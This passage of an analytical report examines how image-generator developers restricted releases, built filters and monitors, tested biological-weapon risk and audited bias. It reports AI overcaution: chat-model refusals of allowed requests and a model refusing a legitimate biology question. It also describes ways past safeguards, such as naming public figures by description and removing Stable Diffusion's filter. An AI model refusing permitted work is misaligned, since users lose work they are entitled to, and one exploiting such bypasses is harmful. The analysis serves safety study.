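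In its July announcement, OpenAI also invited a million people from the waiting list. They got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which produced four pictures. OpenAI later said pricing had allowed it to admit more than a million users, though payment can also discourage abuse.

On 20 September, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reported that OpenAI had lifted its ban on uploading faces, which it had imposed to prevent deepfakes. In its email to users, reproduced in nono.ma's *Uploading and editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back*, OpenAI explained that it had improved its filters and its detection of misuse, and that users wanted the feature back. People had enjoyed trying out hairstyles on themselves, and a reconstructive surgeon had used DALL·E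 to help patients picture the results of an operation. The rules still forbade uploading a photo of anyone without their consent. Filters can't detect whether someone has consented, so OpenAI had to rely on users' honesty to uphold that rule, and on its filters to catch sexual, violent or political edits.

OpenAI removed the waiting list later that month. Its announcement, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), reported more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day. That was too many images to review by hand, so the original reason for a small preview no longer applied and automatic filters had to do most of the screening. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* argues that wider access is part of responsible release because it teaches the developer how people use a system. That is a reasonable argument for staged release, but it can support almost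 any expansion. None of these announcements gives a standard that the filters had to meet before each expansion, so outsiders can't tell whether safety or demand determined the pace.

The controls on DALL·E 2 seem to have worked fairly well. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers later got some sexual images past the safeguards, but say they know of no evidence that anyone used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

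OpenAI had also foreseen that others might follow its example. Its risk report on DALL·E 2, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, warned that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". This somewhat weakens the complaint by Casper and his co-authors that OpenAI ignored imitators, but it also makes the company's position harder to defend, because none of the controls on DALL·E 2 could have stopped an imitator.

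### Google withholds Imagen

Google Research presented its image generator Imagen in May 2022 without releasing the code or a public demo. The project's web page, *Imagen*, gives misuse and social bias as reasons, and the accompanying paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), explains them more fully. The researchers worried that people would use such models for harassment and misinformation. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions. The researchers found cultural biases even in pictures of objects and events.

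Google also had doubts about Imagen's training data. It trained the model on about 860 million pairs of pictures and captions, about 400 million of them from LAION-400M, a public dataset. Other researchers had audited that dataset and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google had filtered some of its data but did not think this made the model suitable for the public.

Imagen was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. When human raters compared its pictures with real photographs, they chose Imagen's as more realistic about 39% of the time, and about 44% of the time when pictures of people were excluded. A figure of 50% would mean that raters had no preference. The researchers gave this weakness as a further reason for not releasing the model.

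Bias is a better reason for withholding a model completely than for limiting the number of users, because a model that nobody can use spreads no stereotypes. However, outsiders can't study a withheld model. Google's researchers knew about the problems in LAION-400M because its makers had published it and others could examine it, but nobody outside Google could examine Imagen. The researchers said they would look for a way to balance the value of outside audits against the risks of unrestricted access.

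Bias mattered even more in Google's decision to withhold a video model. Ho reports in *Imagen Video* that filters could remove much of the explicit and violent content in internal tests, but social biases were harder to detect and filter. Google therefore kept back the model and its code until it could deal with the remaining problems. A filter judges one picture or video at a time, so a developer with good filters for sexual content may still have no filter for bias.

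### Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion

Stability AI also began with restricted access. In August 2022 it gave just over a thousand researchers the code for Stable Diffusion, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The model had no filter against images of public figures. People who wanted the weights had to sign up with an email address and explain why they wanted them. Stability AI planned to let approved applicants download the weights from Hugging Face on 22 August, but they leaked a few days earlier, so anyone it might have rejected could already get a copy.

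Stability AI went ahead with the public release on 22 August. Willison (2022), a software developer writing a week later, stressed that the company had "released the whole thing" and that people with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. The licence allowed commercial use but forbade using the model to break the law, generate false information, discriminate against others or give medical advice. Since people could run the model at home, Stability AI could do little to enforce these terms.

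The release also included a filter for sexual images, but users could easily switch it off. Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that Stability AI had tested whether the model could make sexual images of real people. In September, Hugging Face hosted a version that anyone could use without signing up. Users couldn't remove that version's filter, but they could still download the model and run it without one.

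In a document submitted to the US House of Representatives the following May, Stability AI (2023) said it released models openly "to promote access for all" and to let developers build new products, which ordinary users could then reach through a hosted application. Letting developers build products is a real benefit, and it depends on open weights more than casual use does. But the company couldn't give the weights only to developers who would build responsible products, because anyone could download the same file.

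### Public figures in DALL·E 3

By October 2023, OpenAI had added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT and was trying to keep public figures out of all the images DALL·E 3 generated. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives misinformation, consent and misrepresentation as the reasons. In an early trial, public figures had appeared in just under 2.6% of images, or about 3,500. Some appeared when users hadn't named them, for example in response to a request for "a famous pop-star".

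OpenAI then added several controls. ChatGPT refused some requests, and a longer blocklist caught the names of particular people. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts, changing a request for LeBron James as a jockey to one for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey. A classifier checked the finished picture and removed it if it still showed a public figure.

To test these controls, OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 write 500 prompts that asked for public figures. A classifier found the images with faces, GPT-4 identified the people in them, and human reviewers checked the results. Before the added controls, 2.5% of the images showed public figures, and afterwards none did. The 2.5% is surprisingly low given that the prompts asked for public figures directly, but OpenAI ran the test with DALL·E 3's safeguards in place, so the early version had probably already blocked most of the requests.

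A result of zero also doesn't mean that the controls never fail. If each prompt had a 0.1% chance of producing a public figure, a test of 500 prompts would still find none about 61% of the time. OpenAI's second test, with 500 prompts from the early trial that seemed especially likely to produce public figures, did find some failures:

| Result of the second test | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
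| The image system refused | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | about 36.5% |
| Picture of a public figure | about 0.7% |

The prompts in the second test asked for public figures less explicitly than GPT-4's prompts had. OpenAI's testers had found they could get a picture of a known person by describing the person without giving a name, which a blocklist can't easily catch.

DALL·E 3 also shows how a control meant for one concern can make another worse. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of its training data, it also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, because the web has many sexualised pictures of women and the filter may have been biased. The model then learned less about drawing women in general. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexual images. This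 left more of the mildly sexual pictures in the training data, so the filters on generated images had more to catch.

OpenAI built a new classifier for that job. It first labelled its training examples by their prompts, but a prompt that sounded sexual could produce a harmless picture, so many of the labels were wrong. OpenAI corrected these with the help of a Microsoft image-checking service, then worked on pictures in which only a small area was sexual. It took harmless pictures and pasted a sexual image over a fifth of each. It also pasted harmless images into other harmless pictures, so that the classifier wouldn't label a picture sexual just because it contained a pasted image.

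On a set of 64 difficult pictures, the classifier at first caught only one. After all the improvements, including a check of three overlapping parts of each picture, it caught 50. On a broader test, the share of harmless pictures it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. That rate is still high, but the results show that a more sensitive filter doesn't always block more harmless pictures.

### OpenAI loosens its rules in 2025

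OpenAI changed its approach in March 2025, when it added image generation to the chat model GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced that the company would no longer block all pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to help with education, history, satire and political speech. It kept its rules against sexual deepfakes and instructions for weapons, and still refused to make pictures in the style of a living artist.

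In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained why OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to rules aimed at preventing real harm. Jang thought that AI company employees shouldn't decide what everyone else may create, and that they tend to overlook the good things a restriction stops people from making. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests such as making a person in a picture look heavier, and that refusal implied that being heavy was offensive. Jang also wanted to allow hate symbols in educational settings, and preferred a list that let people opt out of being depicted to having OpenAI decide who was important enough to protect.

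Jang objected to having to justify small everyday benefits, such as a good joke, against hypothetical worst cases. This is a fair objection to banning all pictures of politicians, but it is weaker against restrictions on sexual images of real people, because those harms are not hypothetical. OpenAI kept those restrictions. A weakness of the opt-out is that the people depicted have to know about the list and ask to be on it. It also doesn't protect someone the model has never learned to draw but whose photo a classmate can upload.

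OpenAI stayed strict about pictures of children. At first it didn't allow any edits to realistic photos of them, and it trained a classifier to recognise such photos. In a test with 1,113 of them, the classifier recognised 97%. But about one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, and it failed to recognise 22% of the adults as adults. OpenAI deliberately set it to treat doubtful cases as children. A young-looking adult might therefore be unable to edit their own photo, which is a minor harm compared with allowing a sexual edit of a child's picture.

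Some controls also depend on who the user is. OpenAI bans children under 13 from all its products and limits certain images for users it believes to be under 18. It compares uploads with known child sexual abuse material, and if it confirms a match, it bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the main American hotline. An open model run at home has no equivalent measures. OpenAI's current measures go much further than the sign-up for DALL·E 2, when people gave an email address and stated their intentions, which anyone could have lied about.

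OpenAI also measured how often its safeguards refused requests that its own rules allowed. It ran the same tests with only the filters around the image generator, and then again with the chat model also able to refuse:

| Test prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe results | Allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers trying to break the rules | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| From human testers trying to break the rules | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
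| Based on real-world use | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Based on real-world use | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

Letting the chat model refuse cut unsafe results from the human testers' prompts by about a third but more than doubled needless refusals. With the prompts based on real use, it made little difference to either. In *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on which unsafe images they prevent, because a system that fails only in borderline cases is very different from one that sometimes fails in terrible ones, even if the percentages are the same. Mowshowitz would accept the extra refusals if they stopped the worst material, such as sexual images of identifiable children, and would otherwise prefer a looser system.

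Some abuse doesn't show up in such tests. OpenAI acknowledges that a user may bully someone with a picture that only the victim would recognise as bullying. A filter wouldn't flag a picture of a person eating cake, but the picture may be cruel if classmates have been mocking that person's weight.

OpenAI again restricted who could use a model when it introduced Sora 2, a video generator, later in 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes starting with limited invitations, restricting uploads of pictures that show realistic people, and restricting all video uploads. It names misleading videos and the use of people's likenesses without consent as concerns. Even after loosening its rules in March 2025, OpenAI still used staged release when a new ability brought risks it didn't yet understand well.

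### The filters of ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and published more detailed figures in its *System Card* (2026). The company's main worry was that more realistic pictures would make deepfakes more convincing. It also added a filter for biological risks after tests of whether the model could help people make dangerous substances.

The system has a filter that checks the prompt and another that checks the pictures. To test them, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and let the model generate 3,112 pictures. A separate AI grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke the rules. The image filter would have stopped 598 of these, or 87.3%. The prompt filter would have stopped 529, including 60 that the image filter missed. Together they would have stopped 658, or 96.1%.

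A second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Adding the prompt filter cut the number of missed pictures from 87 to 27. If the two filters' mistakes had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both, so some pictures were hard for both filters.

OpenAI ran the test again in thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. Here the filters caught only 87.5% of the forbidden pictures, which looks much worse than 96.1%. But in thinking mode the model often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture, so it made far fewer forbidden pictures in the first place. The share of all pictures that would reach the user in violation of the rules is

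$$v \times (1 - r)$$

where $v$ is the share of pictures that break the rules and $r$ is the share of those that the filters catch, known as recall.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules ($v$) | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by either filter ($r$) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

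The two modes are therefore about equally safe on this test. The forbidden pictures that remain in thinking mode may be harder to catch, since the model has already dealt with the more obvious requests. This would explain why the prompt filter caught 77% of the forbidden pictures in standard mode but only 48% in thinking mode.

A failure rate below 1% can still matter if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.87% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 58% chance of producing at least one forbidden picture. This figure overstates the danger, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI can suspend the accounts of people who keep trying. But it shows why a host needs to watch for repeated attempts as well as filter each one.

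The results also depend on the grader. If neither the grader nor the filters recognise some kind of harmful picture, it counts as safe. The choice of prompts makes a large difference too. Version 2.0 scored 0.87% in April, but when OpenAI tested it again for its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, 1.64% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The two variants of the new model scored 1.09% and 1.41%, and OpenAI found no statistically significant improvement over 2.0. Comparing these scores with the one from April would wrongly suggest that the newer model was less safe.

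The same card shows that most of the protection against sexual images comes from blocking. When OpenAI used prompts meant to produce forbidden sexual images, the main version of the new model made a harmless picture for only 10.4% of them. The safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. For hateful images, the model made a harmless picture 87.7% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 11.9%. The strong results for sexual content are therefore evidence about a hosted system with its filters on, and give no reason to think the model would be equally safe if someone had the weights and removed the filters.

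### Stated reasons and possible motives

| Release | Main controls | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 preview, April 2022 | At most 400 users | Human review of images and study of misuse |
| DALL·E 2 preview, May 2022 | Users asked not to share realistic faces | Bias |
| Imagen, May 2022 | No code or public demo | Harassment, misinformation, bias and poor training data |
| DALL·E 2 beta, July 2022 | No uploads of realistic faces, no public figures | Deceptive images |
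| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Licence terms and a removable filter | For open release: access for all and new products |
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | No public figures | Misinformation, consent and misrepresentation |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Opt-out for adult public figures, no edits to realistic photos of children | Creative freedom for adults, protection of children |
| Sora 2, 2025 | Invitations and limits on uploads | Use of likenesses without consent, misleading videos |
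| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Filters on prompts and pictures, including one for biological risks | Deepfakes and help with dangerous substances |

Misuse is the most consistent reason for these restrictions. Bias was a reason to hold models back in 2022, but OpenAI soon dealt with it mainly by changing the system. Concern about catastrophe led OpenAI to add a filter in 2026, but the public could still use the model. At least one restriction has little to do with misuse, bias or catastrophe. OpenAI refused to imitate living artists because artists had objected.

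A company can have a good reason for a restriction and also benefit from it. Keeping the weights secret prevents people from removing the filters, but it also protects a product the company sells. Refusing to copy a living artist's style may avoid a lawsuit, and looser rules may attract customers from a competitor. The documents don't show how much such motives mattered. For example, when OpenAI decided to allow face uploads again, its email mentioned both better filters and popular demand, and either could have been the deciding reason.

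A stated reason is more believable when it makes the company look bad. Google had little to gain from saying that its new model was prone to stereotypes and worse at drawing people. OpenAI's admission that its preview wasn't inclusive is credible for the same reason. But a general statement that a company cares about safety is weak evidence, since every company has a reason to make one.

System cards also leave out most of what happens after release. They report tests with prompts the company chose, but none of OpenAI's cards gives the number of forbidden images that reached users in ordinary use. At 4 billion images a week, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 4,000 forbidden images.

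## Expert tests of help with biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI added a biological filter to its image generator in April 2026 because of an expert test. That test and an earlier one on DALL·E 3 are the most direct evidence of whether an image generator could contribute to a catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A fake nude image or a stereotyped picture of a nurse is far below that threshold, so OpenAI deals with both under other policies. According to OpenAI's system card for the language model GPT-5, the framework rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

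### From wrong diagrams to accurate ones

In 2023, while developing DALL·E 3, OpenAI had testers ask it for diagrams and visual instructions that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reports that the testers found minimal risk because the pictures were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and a weapon takes much more than information. Anyone building one also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing often make hard to get.

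Some of these reasons last longer than others. Inaccuracy protects people only until someone trains a better model, and refusals work only while a host controls the system. Materials would still be hard to get even if the images were perfect, but that limits the danger from textbooks and websites just as much, so it isn't specific to image generators. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts or refusals, so it is hard to tell how much of the good result came from the model's inaccuracy, though the testers did find errors in chemistry, biology and physics.

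By March 2025, GPT-4o could put legible text and instructional diagrams in its pictures. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that this brought risks that earlier image models didn't have, but ran no tests under the framework beyond those it had already done on GPT-4o. That makes sense if a picture can only repeat what the chat model would say in words, but less so if a novice finds a diagram easier to follow than a paragraph.

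In April 2026, OpenAI tested whether images from ChatGPT Images 2.0 could help a novice make dangerous substances. It wrote prompts meant to produce such images, for example infographics, and asked a bioweapons expert to judge the results. OpenAI reports that in "limited cases" the expert found the images accurate enough to potentially help a novice with a harmful task.

The new model knew more about the world than its predecessors, could draw dense text and, in thinking mode, could check facts on the web. Heise's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* also mentions more consistent layouts when a picture combines text and symbols. DALL·E 3 had failed mainly because it got the science wrong, and all of these improvements make a scientific diagram more likely to be right. OpenAI didn't publish separate expert results with and without web search, so it isn't clear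 which improvement mattered most. The same abilities make the model useful to a biology teacher, so making it bad at diagrams to remove the danger would also remove much of the benefit.

### Safeguards for a model treated as dangerous

OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards as if Images 2.0 had High capability in biology. It did so as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It had treated a version of GPT-5 the same way in 2025, while saying it had no definitive evidence.

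OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images. The system's monitoring model applies this policy to every request and picture. Afterwards, other models that are strong in biology check users' conversations for misuse, with help from human reviewers. The company suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

OpenAI assembled 772 forbidden images to test the monitor. It reports that the monitor's recall (the share of forbidden images it catches) and precision (the share of flagged images that are forbidden) were comparable to those of its text monitors, but gives no figure for either. Even if the monitor had caught all 772, its true miss rate on similar images could have been as high as about 0.4%.

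A monitor's precision in a test is also a poor guide to its precision in ordinary use, where dangerous pictures are extremely rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 4 billion images each week and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags one harmless picture in 100,000 would also block about 40,000 harmless pictures, so about one flagged picture in 41 would be dangerous. Wrongly suspending an account does more harm than wrongly blocking a picture, which is a minor loss, and this is a good reason to have people review conversations before suspending anyone.

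### Cyberattacks, self-improvement and a second biology test

The framework also covers cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In April, OpenAI saw no evidence of meaningful risk in either area, because an image model can't write and run code in a way that would advance them. An image can contain readable code, but someone would have to copy it out, and a chat model can provide the same code ready to use.

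For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI relied on this argument only for self-improvement. It tested the model's knowledge of cybersecurity and biology directly, using questions designed for language models and telling the image model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither variant of the model reached the High threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept its biological safeguards.

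The September result makes it less likely that the image model itself is a major source of dangerous knowledge. It doesn't overturn the expert's judgement from April, which was about whether particular pictures could help someone. Marking a written answer doesn't measure the extra help a clear diagram could give, and that extra help is the main reason to worry about image generators separately from chatbots. OpenAI hasn't specified a test result that would lead it to remove the safeguards. Keeping them is easy to defend while their drawbacks are small, but if OpenAI would keep them after every reassuring test, the decision depends more on the company's caution than on the evidence.

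### An accurate picture and a successful novice

An expert can tell whether a diagram is correct, but a novice would have to ask for the right diagram, understand it, notice what was missing and then do the laboratory work. No novices took part in the April test, and OpenAI didn't compare the pictures with what people could learn from a search engine or a chatbot. The test therefore shows that the model can produce some accurate and worrying material, but not how much it improves anyone's chance of success.

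*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, run over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 had internet access without AI, and the other 77 had the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone on tasks that represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks.

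| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only nine people finished, five with the internet alone and four with AI, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

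Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence that they had no effect. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project, so a real attempt would be harder with or without AI.

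The trial tested chatbots. Participants could upload images for analysis, but the researchers didn't test whether AI-made diagrams helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn laboratory skills better from demonstrations than from text. If so, pictures could help where text doesn't, but a generated diagram is a poor substitute for watching a person work. A more relevant trial would use harmless tasks and give every participant a chatbot but only half of them an image generator.

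### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

Language models had already done well on tests before the trial began. A researcher who worked on the trial writes for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer.

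One explanation for the gap is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work, which better advice from newer models would do little to replace. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations and found that the models had also often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so at least one obstacle that novices faced in 2025 has become smaller, though the accuracy of the advice isn't enough to estimate how many more people would now succeed.

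The need for tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. But over nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks, so inexperience seems to stop many people when the work is more complicated.

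Greater laboratory success would not necessarily raise the risk of an outbreak proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is an informed guess about a hypothetical result, but if it is roughly right, a large benefit in a trial would be alarming even though most of the novices who succeeded would never hurt anyone.

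### Blocking a topic or restricting the whole generator

The April test is a reason to block some biological and chemical images, but not a good reason to restrict image generation as a whole. The expert found a problem in limited cases within one field. Restricting legitimate uses such as birthday cards and product photos would do nothing about that problem and would place a huge burden on users. Someone looking for help with a weapon could also ask a chatbot.

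The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked for such recipes since the summer of 2025. Some reportedly got step-by-step guides, and OpenAI suspended the accounts. Many of these users may have been curious or testing the system, so the figure is not a count of attempted attacks. But it shows that blocking a topic in an image generator achieves little if the same company's chatbot gives the answer in words, so the company needs to block the topic equally well in text.

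Blocking a topic also has drawbacks, mainly for scientists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a researcher gave several language models a legitimate question about a technique for analysing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models answered, and a molecular biologist gave two open-weight models 85% and Claude Opus 5 75%. One question and one grader can't establish which model is best, but the example shows how a broad filter can block a scientist who can simply use an open model instead. An image filter could also block someone who needs a diagram for a lecture.

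Giving trusted users more access is one way to reduce this drawback. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards. A similar scheme for image generators could let approved laboratories make technical diagrams that the public version refuses. It would have to guard against stolen or shared accounts. But checking the people who need such diagrams would be much easier than checking every user, because there are far fewer of them.

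### What the tests imply for open weights

A developer that published the weights of a model as knowledgeable as Images 2.0 would lose the monitor, the reviews and the account suspensions. Anyone considering such a release should therefore have experts test the model with its filters off. The DALL·E 3 test is a poor guide to the risks of such a release because its reassuring result was partly due to refusals.

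The case against open image models in general is much weaker. OpenAI tested a hosted system that has extensive world knowledge and, in thinking mode, can search the web. An open model that draws attractive pictures but gets science wrong doesn't pose the same risk. DALL·E 3 came out more than a year after Stable Diffusion and still made basic scientific errors, so there is little reason to think the early open models could have helped anyone build a weapon.

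Even an open image model with relevant knowledge should be compared with the open language models that people can already download. If those models provide the same information in words, withholding the image model prevents only the added harm of having a picture as well. Neither OpenAI's tests nor the trial by Hong and colleagues measured that added harm.

Training-data filtering may also work better against this risk than against sexual images. Someone who wants to teach a model to draw naked bodies can easily find suitable pictures online. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of weapons would need accurate technical material, and a novice who could recognise and assemble it would already have much of the information they wanted from the model. An expert could still do the work and share the result, and a model connected to web search could look up some of what its training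 left out.

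## Audits of bias and attempts to correct it

Bias is much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. Developers have tried several ways to correct the biases found in audits. One correction failed so badly that Google stopped its chatbot from generating images of people.

### How an audit works

An audit compares the people in a generator's pictures with a baseline, such as the make-up of the workforce. Auditors often make 100 or more pictures from each prompt. With 100 pictures, a true share of 50% can be measured as anything from about 40% to 60% by chance, so an audit of this size detects only fairly large skews for a single prompt.

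Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, combine the gaps for several groups into one number, the total variation distance:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of group $x$ in the pictures and $Q(x)$ is its share in the baseline. Suppose a town is 50% white, 30% Black and 20% Asian, and a generator's pictures of its residents are 80% white, 10% Black and 10% Asian. The gaps are 30, 20 and 10 percentage points, and half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30, so 30% of the pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the town.

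Most audits use American labour or census statistics as $Q$. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced more Asian people than American data would predict, but noted that its pictures were closer to the world's population. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* reports that when OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 in July 2022 to vary the people in its pictures, it said they now better reflected "the diversity of the world's population". An auditor using American labour statistics could therefore mark a generator down for doing what its developer intended.

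It isn't obvious that image generators should match the real world either. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, so an accurate generator would rarely show a Black lawyer. Mucher and colleagues leave it to schools and other institutions to decide whether they want accuracy or a more equal picture.

Another possible baseline is the training data, which can help show whether a skew comes from the data or from how the model learns. *The Bias Amplification Paradox* compares Stable Diffusion's pictures with captioned training images that mention the same occupations. This comparison is difficult because captions and prompts use words differently, a problem that *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) also notes. For example, if people write "female engineer" under pictures of women but just "engineer" under pictures of men, a model could learn that "engineer" means a man even if half the engineers in its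 training data are women.

### Labelling people who don't exist

The people in generated pictures have no actual race or gender, so an auditor can only record how they look to a person or a program. Mucher and colleagues had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash label their pictures, and two of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 as a check. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.786 between the two researchers and averaged 0.715 between each researcher and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, kappa among all three was only 0.463, mostly because they disagreed about whether people were Hispanic or white. The study's results for Hispanic people are therefore much less reliable than those for other groups.

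Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but lighting and make-up affect the measurement. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, corrected for lighting but noticed that generators often gave women blush, which made their skin measure as darker.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tried to avoid labelling the workers in generated pictures by race or gender. They made 2,040 reference pictures from 68 prompts that named a gender, an ethnicity, both or neither, and a program sorted these into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then checked which cluster each picture of a worker most resembled. This is more careful than assigning everyone to a few categories, but the result still depends on how the program measures similarity.

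Auditors can also ask people whether a picture is stereotyped. For *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), twelve raters scored 300 pictures from 0 to 5 for how strongly each showed a stereotype. The raters were student volunteers from the researchers' group, so people with other backgrounds might have scored the pictures differently.

### The early audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues carried out one of the first large audits in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022; conference publication 2023). They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of ten occupations. By their measure, 99% of the software developers pictured were white, compared with 56% in the United States. Women are a slight majority of American flight attendants but made up all of those in the pictures.

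Stable Diffusion exaggerated some real demographic differences and reversed others. In the United States, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but most of the cooks in the model's pictures were non-white and most of the chefs were white. Bianchi and colleagues think the model had linked whiteness with prestige. Users couldn't easily correct such links by writing better prompts. When the researchers asked for "a white poor person", most of the pictures still showed people with darker skin.

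The exact percentages deserve some caution. Bianchi and colleagues used only three racial categories and labelled the pictures with CLIP, a program that links images with text and that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. The 99% figure is therefore based on CLIP's similarity scores, and human viewers might have labelled some pictures differently.

Luccioni and colleagues tested three generators on 146 occupations. Besides comparing clusters, they had a program write a caption for each picture and counted the captions that mentioned a man or a woman. The table compares these results with American labour statistics.

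| | Women, as a share of captions that mention gender | Pictures in clusters linked to the word "Black", for the fifth of jobs with the most Black workers |
|---|---|---|
| American workforce | 47% women | 22.1% Black |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38% | 16.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 33% | 16.1% |
| DALL·E 2 | 20% | 4.5% |

The cluster figures only roughly approximate the share of Black people. Even so, DALL·E 2 was the most skewed of the three models on both measures, and it was the only one people couldn't download, so hosting a model evidently doesn't make it less biased.

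Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg News audited Stable Diffusion in 2023, generating 300 pictures for each of 14 prompts. Their team labelled each person's gender by hand. Women made up 7% of the pictured doctors and 3% of the judges, compared with 39% and 34% in the American workforce. They were overrepresented in four occupations, all low-paid, including cashier and housekeeper. Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), an interview with the two reporters, describes AI as amplifying bias as well as reproducing it.

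### What newer audits have found

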